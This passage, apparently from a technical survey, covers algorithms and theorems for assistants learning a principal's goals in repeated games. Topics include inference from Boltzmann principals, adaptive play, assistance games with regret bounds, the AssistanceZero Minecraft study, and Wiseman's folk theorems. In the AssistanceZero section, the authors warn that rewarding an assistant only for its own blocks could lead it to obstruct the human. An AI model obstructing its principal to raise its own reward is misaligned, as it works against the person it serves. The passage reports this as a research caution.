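This is a case of the general identifiability problem, and it matters most when circumstances change. If the principal has settled on one of three kinds of report and that kind becomes unavailable, the agent may not know which of the other two to write, because even a no-regret principal may never have compared those two where the agent could observe it.

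### What a Boltzmann principal's mistakes reveal

A Boltzmann principal keeps trying every action, each with a frequency that depends on its payoff. If β = 1 and the principal writes brief reports 73% of the time and full ones 27%, the payoff of a brief report is higher by ln(73/27), or about 1. The agent of Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeats this calculation every round, using all the choices it has seen. It takes the logarithm of each action's frequency, divides by β, and adds a constant. The agent can't infer this constant from the choices, so it uses the one that makes the payoffs sum to a fixed total.

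The agent's estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The observed frequencies contain sampling noise, which shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t rounds. The early choices also reflect the principal's own mistaken estimates, which adds an error proportional to f(t)/t. If f(t) grows as √t, the agent's total error over T rounds grows as √T, up to a logarithmic factor, so its average error per round goes to zero.

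Choices the principal makes while still learning can distort the agent's estimate for a long time. Suppose the principal chooses at random for 20 rounds and then, having learned the payoffs, writes brief reports 73% of the time. After 100 rounds, about 68% of all the reports are brief, from which the agent would infer a difference of 0.78 instead of 1. After 1,000 rounds, it would infer 0.98. *Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) addresses a similar problem by discarding data from an initial phase.

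The objectives of a reliable principal are harder to infer. In the proof, errors are counted only after the principal has tried every action, and the bound grows as the least likely action becomes rarer. With payoffs of 1 and 0 and β = 5, a principal with accurate estimates picks the worse action only 0.7% of the time, so that action first appears after about 150 rounds on average. Not knowing β is also a problem here, because an agent that wrongly assumed β = 1 for this principal would infer a payoff difference of 5 instead of 1.

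### The open cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that when a Boltzmann principal faces the same choice every round, some method keeps the total KL divergence to at most a constant multiple of β√(nT), where n is the number of actions. They conjecture a similar bound for tasks with several situations.

They also list the best-response error as open, but a weaker bound follows from what they have proved. Suppose no estimated payoff is off by more than e. At worst, the agent underestimates the best action by e and overestimates the one it picks by e, so the best-response error is at most 2e. A similar argument bounds the KL divergence. Like the original bound, these hold only once the principal has tried every action, and they weaken when some action is rare, so proving the conjectures would still be an advance.

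Abdel Sadek and colleagues also state that any bound f(T) on KL divergence gives a bound of the same order on the best-response error. Their printed proof supports only a bound of order √(T × f(T)), because the lost payoff can be proportional to the square root of the divergence. If the divergence grows as √T, the best-response error could grow as T^(3/4) instead of √T.

### Helping without inferring the objective

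A powered exoskeleton is supposed to make walking easier. The wearer adapts their gait to save energy, but the device can measure only their movement, not their effort. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) gives an algorithm for an agent in this position. The agent structures the interaction so that the principal's efforts to improve its own action also improve the agent's, and it never estimates what the principal wants.

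Both sides want to minimise the same cost C(x, u), where x is the principal's action and u the agent's. The agent sees the actions but never the cost. Play proceeds in epochs, each with many steps:

1. The agent starts from the last pair of actions, (x₀, u₀). It draws a direction L from a fixed set and commits to the response u = u₀ + νL(x − x₀). The number ν is the response gain.
2. The principal adapts for the whole epoch, using whatever learning method it has. Any change in x now changes u too, so the principal is in effect adjusting both actions along a line.
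3. The pair of actions they reach becomes the starting point of the next epoch.

The response is affine, meaning it is the sum of a fixed part and a part proportional to the change in x. Committing to it gives the agent considerable influence. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) found in three experiments that people's actions matched the best they could do under the constraint the machine imposed.

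Suppose the cost is ½x² + ½u², which is lowest when both actions are 0. The pair starts at x = 0 and u = 1, where the cost is 0.5. If the agent kept u at 1, the principal could not lower the cost. If instead νL = ½, the agent responds with u = 1 + ½x. The principal's best choice is then x = −0.4, which lowers u to 0.8 and the cost to 0.4.

The agent only draws lines through the latest pair of actions, so using the same slope again would reproduce the old line and change nothing. With a slope of −½, the principal moves to x = 0.24, u falls to 0.48 and the cost falls to 0.144. Another epoch with a slope of ½ reduces the cost to 0.052.

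If the agent picks one of the two slopes at random each time, it wastes half the epochs after the first. The other half each remove 64% of the cost, so the expected cost falls by 32% per epoch. After ten epochs it is about 0.012.

### The assumptions and the noise floor

The poster for the work, Isa's *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, lists three assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** The gradient ∇C, which gives the slope of the cost in each direction, changes by at most a constant M times the distance moved.
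- **The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition.** For some μ > 0, ½‖∇C‖² ≥ μ(C − C*) everywhere, where C* is the lowest possible cost. The slope can therefore be zero only where the cost is lowest, and must be steep where the cost is high.
- **Subspace alignment.** Roughly, the lines the agent offers must point toward lower costs often enough. An agent that only ever used the slope ½ in the example would violate this.

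These conditions lead to steady progress by a standard argument. Suppose the agent's lines capture, on average, a share a of the squared slope ‖∇C‖². By smoothness, the best point on the line then lowers the expected cost by at least a‖∇C‖²/(2M). By the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, this reduction is at least (aμ/M)(C − C*), so each epoch removes at least a fraction aμ/M of the remaining excess cost. In the example, M and μ are both 1 and a is 0.32, which gives the 32% reduction.

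Isa states the general result for the pair of actions z_k after k epochs:

E[C(z_k) − C*] ≤ ρ^k (C(z₀) − C*) + ε∞

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If the principal's learning involves no randomness, ε∞ is zero and the bound on the excess cost shrinks by the same factor every epoch, which is called linear convergence. If the learning is noisy, ε∞ is the noise floor, and the theorem allows an excess cost of up to ε∞ in every epoch forever, so it isn't a no-regret guarantee for such a principal.

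The agent's designer can trade speed against noise. With slopes of ±0.1 instead of ±½, progress would be slower, and the expected cost in the example would still be about 0.41 after ten epochs. A high response gain, on the other hand, magnifies the principal's errors. If the principal misses its best x by 0.1, the cost rises by about 0.006 when the slope is ½, but by 0.13 when the slope is 5. Epoch length involves a similar trade-off. Isa notes that longer epochs let the principal adapt more fully, which speeds up progress from one epoch to the next, but can bring more noise per epoch. They also use up more rounds, which matters to an impatient principal.

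The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition excludes many realistic objectives. A principal might like short reports with many charts and also long reports with none, but dislike everything in between. The loop could then settle on the worse of the two, since no small change from there would be an improvement. The method also needs actions that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between a brief report and a full one.

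### The experiments

Isa reports an experiment with 80 human participants, ten for each starting point. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes an experiment of the same size with an earlier version of the algorithm. The participants, recruited online, moved a mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's radius showed the cost, which depended on both the mouse and the agent's action. The agent observed the mouse but not the cost.

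In the 2025 version, the agent kept an explicit estimate of the best pair of actions. It started from one of eight points, each 0.65 away from the true optimum. In each of ten iterations, the participant played two ten-second trials. The agent held its action constant in one and responded to the mouse in the other. It then updated its estimate from the average actions in the last five seconds of each trial. If the participant always responded perfectly, the estimate's error would halve with every iteration after the first and end below 0.001. Isa and colleagues found that the estimates converged rapidly to the optimum from all eight starting points and agreed closely with their simulations. The trials took 200 seconds in total, excluding attention checks.

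They also tested three larger versions, with 20 participants each, in which the participant, the agent or both controlled two numbers instead of one. The estimates converged in these too, but the experiments took longer. With two numbers on each side, each iteration required five 25-second trials, so ten iterations took about 21 minutes. The number of trials per iteration was one more than the product of the two dimensions, so ten numbers on each side would have required 101 trials per iteration. The 2026 algorithm draws one direction per epoch instead of testing them all, though it may need more epochs.

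These participants had a much easier task than a person who is still learning what they want. The experimenters chose the cost and displayed it continuously, and participants who repeatedly failed the attention checks could not continue. Isa and colleagues call the prescribed cost a key limitation and propose testing the algorithm on assisted walking, where researchers can measure the energy a person uses.

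In a second experiment, Isa and colleagues replaced the human with a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error. This agent and the helper shared the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard test problem. They again report consistent convergence. This is some evidence that the method can work with a principal that improves gradually, although the experimenters again set the principal's objective.

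### What each method gives up

An agent that copies the principal needs no value for β and no model of how the principal learns. But it can only become as good as the principal, one round later, and it learns nothing it could use if the options changed. Inferring payoffs from a Boltzmann principal does give the agent knowledge it could use then, but requires a much stronger assumption about how the principal makes mistakes.

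The method of Isa, Burden and Ratliff can reach a result that the principal could not have reached alone. In the numerical example, the principal was stuck at a cost of 0.5 until the agent began to respond. But the agent stores no payoffs, so it must start again if the objective changes. The principal must also notice the cost of the two actions together, and the agent must keep its response fixed long enough for the principal to adapt. Keeping the response fixed also avoids some of the instability that can arise when both sides adapt at once.

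These differences are large for a principal with an effective horizon of 100 rounds. If the principal's own regret is at most √T, an agent that copies it loses at most 11 points over those rounds. With epochs of ten rounds, the adaptive agent could reduce the loss in the example from 0.5 to about 0.012, if ten rounds were enough for the principal to find its best response. An agent inferring payoffs from a Boltzmann principal with β = 5 would probably not see the principal take the worse action in the first 50 rounds, and would have about an even chance of seeing it within 100.

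## Algorithms for repeated assistance with a shared payoff

The principals in the last section chose actions for their reward, and the agent learned from those actions. A principal who shares the agent's payoff also has a reason to choose actions that teach the agent, even when they bring less immediate reward. The 2016 model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, also called an assistance game, treats the principal's and the agent's choices as a single problem.

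### Actions that earn and actions that teach

Suppose the principal always wants brief reports or always wants full ones, and the assistant doesn't know which. In each round, the two act at the same time, and then each sees what the other did. While the assistant writes its report, the principal can either edit the newsletter, which is worth 0.3, or draft a sample paragraph in the style it wants, which is worth 0.1.

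Editing the newsletter is the best action in the current round whichever type the principal is, so the assistant learns nothing about the type from it. If the principal edits every round, the assistant keeps guessing and the pair averages 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 per round. If the principal drafts a sample in the first round, the pair earns only 0.6 in that round but 1.3 in each one after it. Over 100 rounds, the pair earns 129.3 instead of 80. Drafting the sample loses 0.2 once and gains 0.5 in every later round, so it is worthwhile for any principal with a discount factor above 2/7.

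Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a similar point with their office-supplies robot, which watches the human make two items before it acts. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who considers only the value of these two items makes two staples. The robot then infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more. In the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

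An agent that assumes each of its principal's actions maximises immediate reward can be wrong, because a sensible principal has reason to give up some immediate reward to teach the agent. In simulations with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared demonstrations that maximised immediate reward with demonstrations chosen to teach. The robot performed better after the teaching demonstrations, even though its inference method assumed that demonstrations maximised immediate reward.

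### The repeated game and its benchmark

The 2016 work describes the best pair of strategies but does not show how two separate learners could arrive at it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms that provably lead the learners there, at least approximately. In their game, the principal acts first, the assistant responds, and the preference θ may change from round to round. Both players receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

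Both sides learn from feedback. The assistant gets only bandit feedback, whereas the principal knows θ and can calculate the reward for every combination of actions.

A policy for the principal assigns an action to each preference, and a policy for the assistant assigns a response to each action of the principal. The full definition of assistance regret includes a factor α between 0 and 1:

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward actually earned)

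If regret grows more slowly than T with α = 1, the principal and assistant eventually do as well on average as the best fixed pair. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve regret that grows this slowly only for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. In the earlier example, where the principal types one of two words and the wanted kind of report changes at random, the best pair earns 1 per round. The theorem guarantees a long-run average of only 0.632, not much better than the 0.5 that the assistant could earn by guessing.

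### Where 1 − 1/e comes from

A single planner can choose policies for both the assistant and the principal. Once it has chosen the assistant's policy, the principal's follows, because for each preference the principal takes the action that draws the most valuable response. The planner therefore only has to choose the assistant's policy, which assigns one response to each of the principal's actions. The value of that policy for a given preference is the value of its best response.

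Adding options to a menu has diminishing returns. Suppose the principal has six recurring needs. A brief report meets needs 1, 2 and 3, a full report meets 3, 4 and 5, and a report with charts meets 5 and 6. Adding the report with charts covers two more needs if the menu has only the brief report, but only one more, need 6, if it has both the brief and full reports. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and good approximate methods exist for maximising functions that have it.

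The number of menus grows exponentially with the number of actions the principal can take. With ten actions and ten possible responses to each, there are ten billion menus. So the planner first solves an easier problem in which an entry can be fractional, for example one-third brief and two-thirds full. For each preference, the planner adds up the fractions of the entries that satisfy it and caps the total at 1. It then draws a real menu at random, using the fractions as probabilities.

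Drawing the real menu at random can lose some value. Suppose only a report with charts will satisfy a certain preference, and each of k entries on the menu is a 1/k share of that report. The shares add up to 1, so the preference counts as fully satisfied in the easier problem. But if the planner draws each entry independently, there is a (1 − 1/k)^k probability that the real menu has no report with charts. This probability is 25% for two entries and about 30% for three, and it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, as k grows. The real menu therefore keeps at least 63.2% of the value counted in the easier problem, on average. The algorithm uses a more careful draw with the same guarantee.

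A better method of rounding would not help in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that finding the best menu is at least as hard as the maximum coverage problem, which asks for the k sets in a collection that together contain the most elements. They treat the elements as preferences and the sets as the assistant's responses, and the principal's k actions serve only as signals. Feige proved in 1998 that approximating maximum coverage by a factor better than 1 − 1/e is NP-hard. A fast learner with a better factor could achieve that factor for maximum coverage by playing the corresponding game, so no such learner exists unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

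This limit concerns computing time in large games, not what the assistant can learn. The two-word example has only four menus, so a planner can check them all and aim for the full reward. The next analysis, of how the two sides coordinate, also works for α = 1.

### The three parts of the regret

Without a planner in charge of both sides, the principal can run the planner's algorithm privately. In each round, it computes the pair of policies the planner would choose, based on past preferences, and plays its own half. The assistant doesn't know what the planner chose and has to learn the other half from rewards. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the assistance regret is then at most

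(planner's regret) + (assistant's tracking regret over S segments) + δT

where S is a limit on how often the planner changes its pair of policies, and δ is the probability that it exceeds that limit.

The planner's regret is what the pair would lose even if the assistant always played its half correctly. It is of order M_A·M_H·√T, where M_A and M_H are the numbers of actions available to the assistant and the principal.

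Tracking regret compares the assistant with the best sequence of policies that changes only a limited number of times. Ordinary regret, which compares it with the best fixed policy, would not be enough here. Suppose the planner swaps the meanings of the two words halfway through 1,000 rounds. The best fixed policy interprets the words correctly in only half the rounds and earns 500, so an assistant with no ordinary regret might also earn only 500. The best sequence with one change earns 1,000, and an assistant with low tracking regret must earn close to that.

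To achieve this, the assistant runs a separate learner for each of the principal's actions, so it would have one for each word. Each learner uses Fixed-Share, a standard algorithm that keeps the weight on every response high enough to recover quickly. The tracking regret grows as √(TS), ignoring a logarithmic factor and the dependence on the numbers of actions.

The last term covers the unlikely case that the planner changes its policies more than S times, when the pair could lose up to 1 in every round. Setting δ = 1/T limits the expected loss from this case to 1 point in total.

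The proof of the bound adds and subtracts the planner's reward in the expression for regret, which splits the regret into two parts. The first is the planner's own regret. The second is the difference between the planner's reward and the actual reward, which comes entirely from the assistant's responses because the principal always follows its part of the planner's policy. The planner's policy for the assistant is fixed between changes, so the assistant's loss is at most its tracking regret.

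The planner should therefore change its policies rarely, while the assistant should adapt quickly. If the planner chose new policies every round, the assistant would have nothing stable to learn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues stabilise the planner with an optimisation method that usually keeps its current solution. They also reuse the same random numbers in every draw, so the menu can change only when the fractional solution does.

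The planner then makes S changes, where S is on the order of √T up to logarithmic factors, so √(TS) grows as T^(3/4) up to such factors. For example, with 10,000 rounds and 100 changes, √(TS) is 1,000. This term dominates, so the assistance regret of the whole system grows at the same rate.

The bound also grows with the numbers of actions, because its main term is multiplied by M_H^(5/4) × M_A^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average loss falls to 0.1 after about 2.8 million rounds with two actions on each side, and after about a trillion with ten. These are upper bounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the numbers of actions may be loose. Even so, the theorem gives no guarantee for a principal with an effective horizon of 100 rounds.

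Sparser feedback would slow the assistant further, though not disastrously. If it saw its reward in a random 10% of rounds, it could give each observed reward ten times the weight. Its estimates would be right on average but noisier, and the bound on its tracking regret would grow by a factor of about √10, or 3.2.

### What a shared code adds

The assistant loses most of its reward while relearning its policy after each change. If the assistant and principal agree in advance on a code that translates sequences of the principal's actions into policies, the principal can transmit the new policy. Regret then grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because even when the principal has only one available action, the assistant still faces an ordinary learning problem with this lower bound.

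The protocol has three steps:

1. Before play, but after nature has fixed the preferences, the two sides draw a random string of 2 log T actions, where the base of the logarithm is M_H. This string will announce a change of policy.
2. Whenever the planner changes its policies, the principal plays the string and then the code for the assistant's new policy.
3. The assistant watches for the string, decodes the policy that follows and plays it until the next announcement.

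The string is long enough that it has at most a 1/T chance of appearing by accident in ordinary play.

In this version the assistant doesn't use its rewards, so the guarantee would hold even if it never saw one. But assuming an agreed code removes much of the original problem. The assistant no longer infers what the principal wants, because the principal tells it what to do in every situation.

The logarithmic factors are large here. With two actions on each side and a million rounds, announcing a policy takes 42 actions, 40 for the string and two for the policy itself. The proof allows for about 27,600 policy changes, and announcing them all would take more than a million rounds. Allowing fewer changes would reduce the rounds used for announcements but increase the planner's regret. It is still unknown whether two learners can achieve √T regret without a code.

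### When preferences react to past play

The guarantees require nature to fix the sequence of preferences before play begins. Suppose instead that an adversary chooses each preference after studying the earlier rounds. The principal might want any of three kinds of report but has only two words for requesting one. In hindsight, the principal and agent could have ignored the kind the principal wanted least often and been right in at least two-thirds of rounds.

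During play, the adversary can do better than that against the pair. For each word, the assistant can choose at most one kind of report with probability above 1/2. Two words can therefore cover at most two kinds, which leaves a third that the assistant interprets correctly with probability at most 1/2. If the adversary picks that kind every round, the pair loses at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of a point per round, however long they play. This holds for any learning algorithms, as long as the two sides choose independently given what the adversary has seen.

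Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure this loss against the full reward of the best pair. The three-report example would not be a failure if the benchmark were 63.2% of that reward, because the benchmark would fall to about 0.42 and the pair may still earn 0.5. With five kinds of report and four words, the lower benchmark is 0.506 and the same argument works, though the loss per round is very small.

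The result rules out an algorithm that can handle every possible reaction to past play, but leaves open which milder reactions an assistant could handle. For example, an editor who tires of brief reports after a month of them reacts in a regular way, unlike an adversary, and an assistant might learn to anticipate it.

### What the principal has to compute

The theorem requires the assistant only to know its own available actions and see its rewards. The principal, by contrast, must know the reward for every combination of preference, action and response, remember all its past preferences, and update a probability distribution over fractional menus in each round. This takes polynomial time, but a person couldn't do it in their head.

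The principal must also follow the planner even when doing so seems pointless. Suppose the planner has just assigned "blue" to mean a brief report, but the assistant still responds to "blue" with a full one. Most people would go back to the word that previously got them a brief report. The proof requires the principal to keep typing "blue" until the assistant adopts the new meaning.

These demands are reasonable if the principal is a program, or if software translates a person's preferences into signals. A human editor is unlikely to meet them. If the principal just follows its habits, an assistant with low tracking regret will still learn to respond well to those habits, but the pair can settle on a poor convention, such as using the same word for everything.

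Other versions of the assistance game also demand a lot of the principal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the principal's best strategy generally depends on what the assistant currently believes. Either side can compute that belief if both know the prior and the principal's policy. A principal who misjudges what the assistant has understood may therefore choose the wrong thing to teach.

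### AssistanceZero: training against a model of the human

Designers can also model how people behave and train the assistant to respond to that model, instead of asking the human to follow an algorithm. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, did this in the video game Minecraft. The assistant tries to help a human build a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both players gain 1 point when either correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 when either does so incorrectly. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20.

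The assistant sees the rewards during training on other houses. With a new house, its only evidence is the human's actions. It has also learned from training what houses tend to look like, so it can complete a roof after seeing part of one.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the assistant's behaviour directly in response to reward. The assistant built almost nothing. They suggest that most of its early blocks were wrong, so what it learned most clearly from the noisy reward was to stop placing them. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could give an assistant a reason to obstruct the human and place the blocks itself.

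The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero must be given the rules and the reward, but an assistant is given neither the goal nor the human's next move. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both, and uses the predictions in its search.

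Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with two different models of a human builder, on houses that had not appeared in training:

| Model of the human | Assistant | Share of house completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
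| Imitation plus planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation plus planning | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation plus planning | Fine-tuned on an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation plus planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The pretrained assistant predicts the human's next action and takes it when confident, much like a code-completion tool. The fine-tuned one also imitates an experienced player acting as an assistant. Removing the search after training did not reduce AssistanceZero's performance in the first comparison, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play.

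The comparison with fine-tuning is less conclusive than it looks from the results. The expert demonstrations came from only nine episodes, while AssistanceZero's designers could train it in simulation for as long as they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage in training a chatbot, because it requires people to judge single actions, and it would be hard to decide whether moving left was more helpful than moving up.

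### The study with people

Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they were playing with. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

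Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the human removed a block or two, it removed the remaining extra blocks. An assistant can learn a lot from a single correction if it has a model of how walls usually look.

The study was small, and every participant had a complete, unchanging blueprint. It therefore tests whether an assistant can infer a goal the principal already knows in full, and provides little evidence about principals who are still deciding what they want. The method also has no regret bound. It searches for a good response to one fixed model of the human, so its success with real people depends on that model's accuracy.

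The choice of player model made a large difference. In five minutes alone, real players completed 42% of a house. A simulated player trained to maximise reward completed 97%, one that only imitated people completed 17%, and one that combined imitation with planning completed 44%. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight player models and tested each assistant with all the other models. The assistants trained with reward-maximising players did worst, including the one whose player had the Boltzmann-style randomness discussed in the last section.

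### Later evidence on simulated principals

Researchers who train chatbots with simulated users have since found the same sensitivity. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a study in which 283 people chatted with pairs of assistants side by side. An assistant trained with a simulated user built by supervised fine-tuning did significantly better than the original assistant, while one trained with another simulated user did only marginally better.

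*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant to ask useful questions when a request was unclear. With real participants, the trained assistant produced significantly better results on all four measures of quality when people answered three to five questions. Training made the assistant ask simulated users more questions, but did not increase the number it asked real people. The simulation therefore predicted the improvement in quality better than it predicted the change in how many questions the assistant asked.

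Even with a good model of the principal, an assistant may be unable to consider the principal's actual goal. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games can't represent the open-ended and changing preferences that people bring to a chatbot. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change, but only within a fixed set for which the principal knows every reward. In Minecraft, the goal is always some arrangement of ten types of block. If an editor asks for a kind of report that nobody had thought of, that preference is outside any such set, and neither the regret bound nor the Minecraft results apply.

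## Repeated games with unknown payoffs and visible actions

Assistance games assume that the principal and the agent share a payoff and that the principal knows what it is. But when an editor and a writer gain access to an archive, each may prefer that the other search it, so their interests partly conflict. Neither knows the payoffs, because the archive may be worthless. The folk theorem allows for conflict but assumes that the players know the payoffs. Patient players often don't need that knowledge if they can see each other's actions.

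### Wiseman's theorem

Before play begins, nature draws a state of the world, which fixes the payoff table for every round. Wiseman (2005), in *A Partial Folk Theorem for Games with Unknown Payoff Distributions*, compares the players' situation to a single decision maker's bandit problem. But in a game, each player may prefer to let someone else give up payoff to get the information.

The theorem starts from a target for each state, which can be any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational in that state's table. Suppose that actions are visible, information about the state is public, and the players are patient enough. There is then a sequential equilibrium in which the players experiment, learn the state and receive payoffs close to its target. (In a sequential equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply from each point in the game onward, given beliefs that fit what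 has happened so far.)

### Who pays for the experiment

Suppose the archive is useful with probability 1/4. Every round, the principal and the agent each decide whether to search it for the other. A search lowers the searcher's payoff by 1. It raises the other player's payoff by 2 if the archive is useful and by 0 if it is useless. The table lists the principal's payoff first.

| Principal, agent | Useful archive | Useless archive |
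|---|---|---|
| Search, search | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Search, skip | −1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Skip, search | 2, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Skip, skip | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier if the archive is useful, and every search is wasted if it is not. The minmax payoff is 0 for both players in both states. A natural target is a payoff of 1 for each player when the archive is useful and 0 when it is not.

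The players can't reach that target without learning the state. If they always search, they get 1 in the useful state but −1 in the useless one. If they search together half the time, they get 0.5 and −0.5. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, make the same comparison in general terms, with players reaching a smaller set of payoffs when their play can't vary with the state.

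Suppose both players search in round 1 and see the results. They continue searching if the archive is useful and stop if it is useless. If either player skips a search that the plan requires, neither ever searches again.

The first search costs each player 0.5 on average, since 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × (−1) = −0.5. After that, each earns 1 per round with probability 1/4. The plan is therefore worth −0.5(1 − δ) + 0.25δ, which is positive when δ is above 2/3. But a player who skips the first search still benefits from the other's, and expects 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 in that round and nothing afterwards. Following the plan is a best reply only if

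−0.5(1 − δ) + 0.25δ ≥ 0.5(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 4/5.

When δ is between 2/3 and 4/5, both players would gain from the plan, but each would gain more by leaving the first search to the other. When δ is 0.99, the plan is an equilibrium that gives each player 1 if the archive is useful and −0.01 if it is not.

An unequal target requires more patience from the player who gets less. If a player expects s per round from a useful archive, it will make the first search only if δ is at least 4/(4 + s). The lottery described earlier gave one player 0.2 and the other 1.4, so they need a δ of at least 0.95 and 0.74 respectively. A player who expected 0 would refuse to search at any δ below 1.

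The threat of losing the other's searches matters here. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, by Heidhues, Rady and Strack, studies players who face identical choices between a safe and a risky option. When everyone sees the payoffs, the players free-ride so much that they stop experimenting at the same belief as a single agent would, even if they can coordinate through a mediator. Nobody can threaten to withhold much, because once the players know that the risky option is better, each will take it whatever the others did before. This is compatible with Wiseman's theorem, because a single agent also experiments longer as it becomes more patient.

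### Testing beliefs when results are noisy

One round would rarely settle whether an archive is useful. Suppose a search of a useful archive finds something only half the time, and the find is worth 4 to the other player. The average payoffs are the same as before. A single find proves that the archive is useful, but a failed search only makes that less likely. The players now need a rule for when to give up:

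1. **Experiment.** Both players search for up to K rounds.
2. **Test beliefs.** If either search finds something, they conclude that the archive is useful. If all 2K searches fail, they treat it as useless.
3. **Play for the target.** They keep searching a useful archive and abandon a useless one.
4. **Punish refusal.** If anyone skips a required search, during the test or afterwards, neither player searches again.

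*Strategic learning in games with symmetric information* (Vieille and Gossner, 2003) characterises equilibrium payoffs using simple strategies that broadly consist of an exploration phase followed by a phase in which the players collect payoffs.

The last round of the test is the hardest to enforce, because the players reach it only after a run of failures. Let p be the probability they then assign to the archive being useful. Searching instead of skipping lowers a player's current payoff by 1. It preserves a future payoff of 1 per round if the archive is useful and at least one of the two searches succeeds, which has probability 3p/4. Both players therefore search only if δ × 3p/4 is at least 1 − δ.

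| Rounds in the test | Belief that the archive is useful before the last round | Chance of abandoning a useful archive | Shortest effective horizon that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | About 6 rounds |
| 2 | 7.7% | 6.3% | About 18 rounds |
| 3 | 2.0% | 1.6% | About 66 rounds |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.4% | About 258 rounds |

A pair of players with an effective horizon of 100 rounds can sustain a three-round test but not a four-round one. With the three-round test, each player averages about 0.985 if the archive is useful and −0.03 if it is useless. An average closer to 1 in the useful state requires a longer test, which only more patient players will complete.

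### Punishing before the state is known

In the archive game, refusing to search is the harshest punishment in both states. In other games, the harshest punishment depends on the state, which the players may not know yet.

Suppose an agent refuses to experiment, and the principal can respond by assigning it only charts or only text. In state A, the agent earns 0 from charts and 1 from text. In state B, the payoffs are reversed. A principal who knew the state could hold the agent to 0, so a target of 0.2 for the agent is individually rational in both states. But if the principal considers the states equally likely and learns nothing more, the agent expects 0.5 from either assignment, so it prefers the punishment to cooperating for 0.2.

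In this example, making the agent's earnings public solves the problem. The principal assigns charts for one round and checks the agent's earnings. If the agent earned 1, the state is B and the principal switches to text. Because the punishment also reveals the state, it can hold a patient agent's payoff close to 0. If the principal couldn't see the earnings, it might reward the agent indefinitely while trying to punish it.

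A player may therefore want to keep the others ignorant. Yamamoto (2012), in *Individual Learning and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, notes that strategic players might deviate to slow learning. Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), in *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, write that a player who can stop its opponents from learning the state may secure significantly more than its minmax payoff. They rule this out by assuming that some combination of actions generates different signals in different states, even if any one player deviates from it.

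When actions are visible, the players know who refused to take part in an experiment. They would lose that advantage if actions were hidden. A principal who already knew the state might also have reasons to conceal it.

### When each player sees only its own payoffs

Suppose that in the noisy archive game, each player sees only what it receives from the other's search. In round 1, the agent receives something useful and the principal receives nothing. The agent now knows that the archive is useful, while the principal's belief that it is useful has fallen from 25% to 14%. Neither player knows what the other received, so the agent doesn't know how pessimistic the principal has become.

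Each player could try to exploit the other's uncertainty. Sugaya and Yamamoto describe two firms that enter a new market and see each other's prices but not each other's sales. A firm that thinks the market is poor may still charge a high price, because its rival may take this as a sign of good sales and raise its own price later.

*A partial folk theorem for games with private learning* (Wiseman, 2012) extends the 2005 result to games in which players see their own payoffs privately. Actions are still visible, and after each round everyone sees a noisy public signal of the state. The signal may be more informative after some actions than others. For any feasible and individually rational target payoffs in each state, patient players again have an equilibrium in which they learn the state as precisely as they like and come close to the target payoffs.

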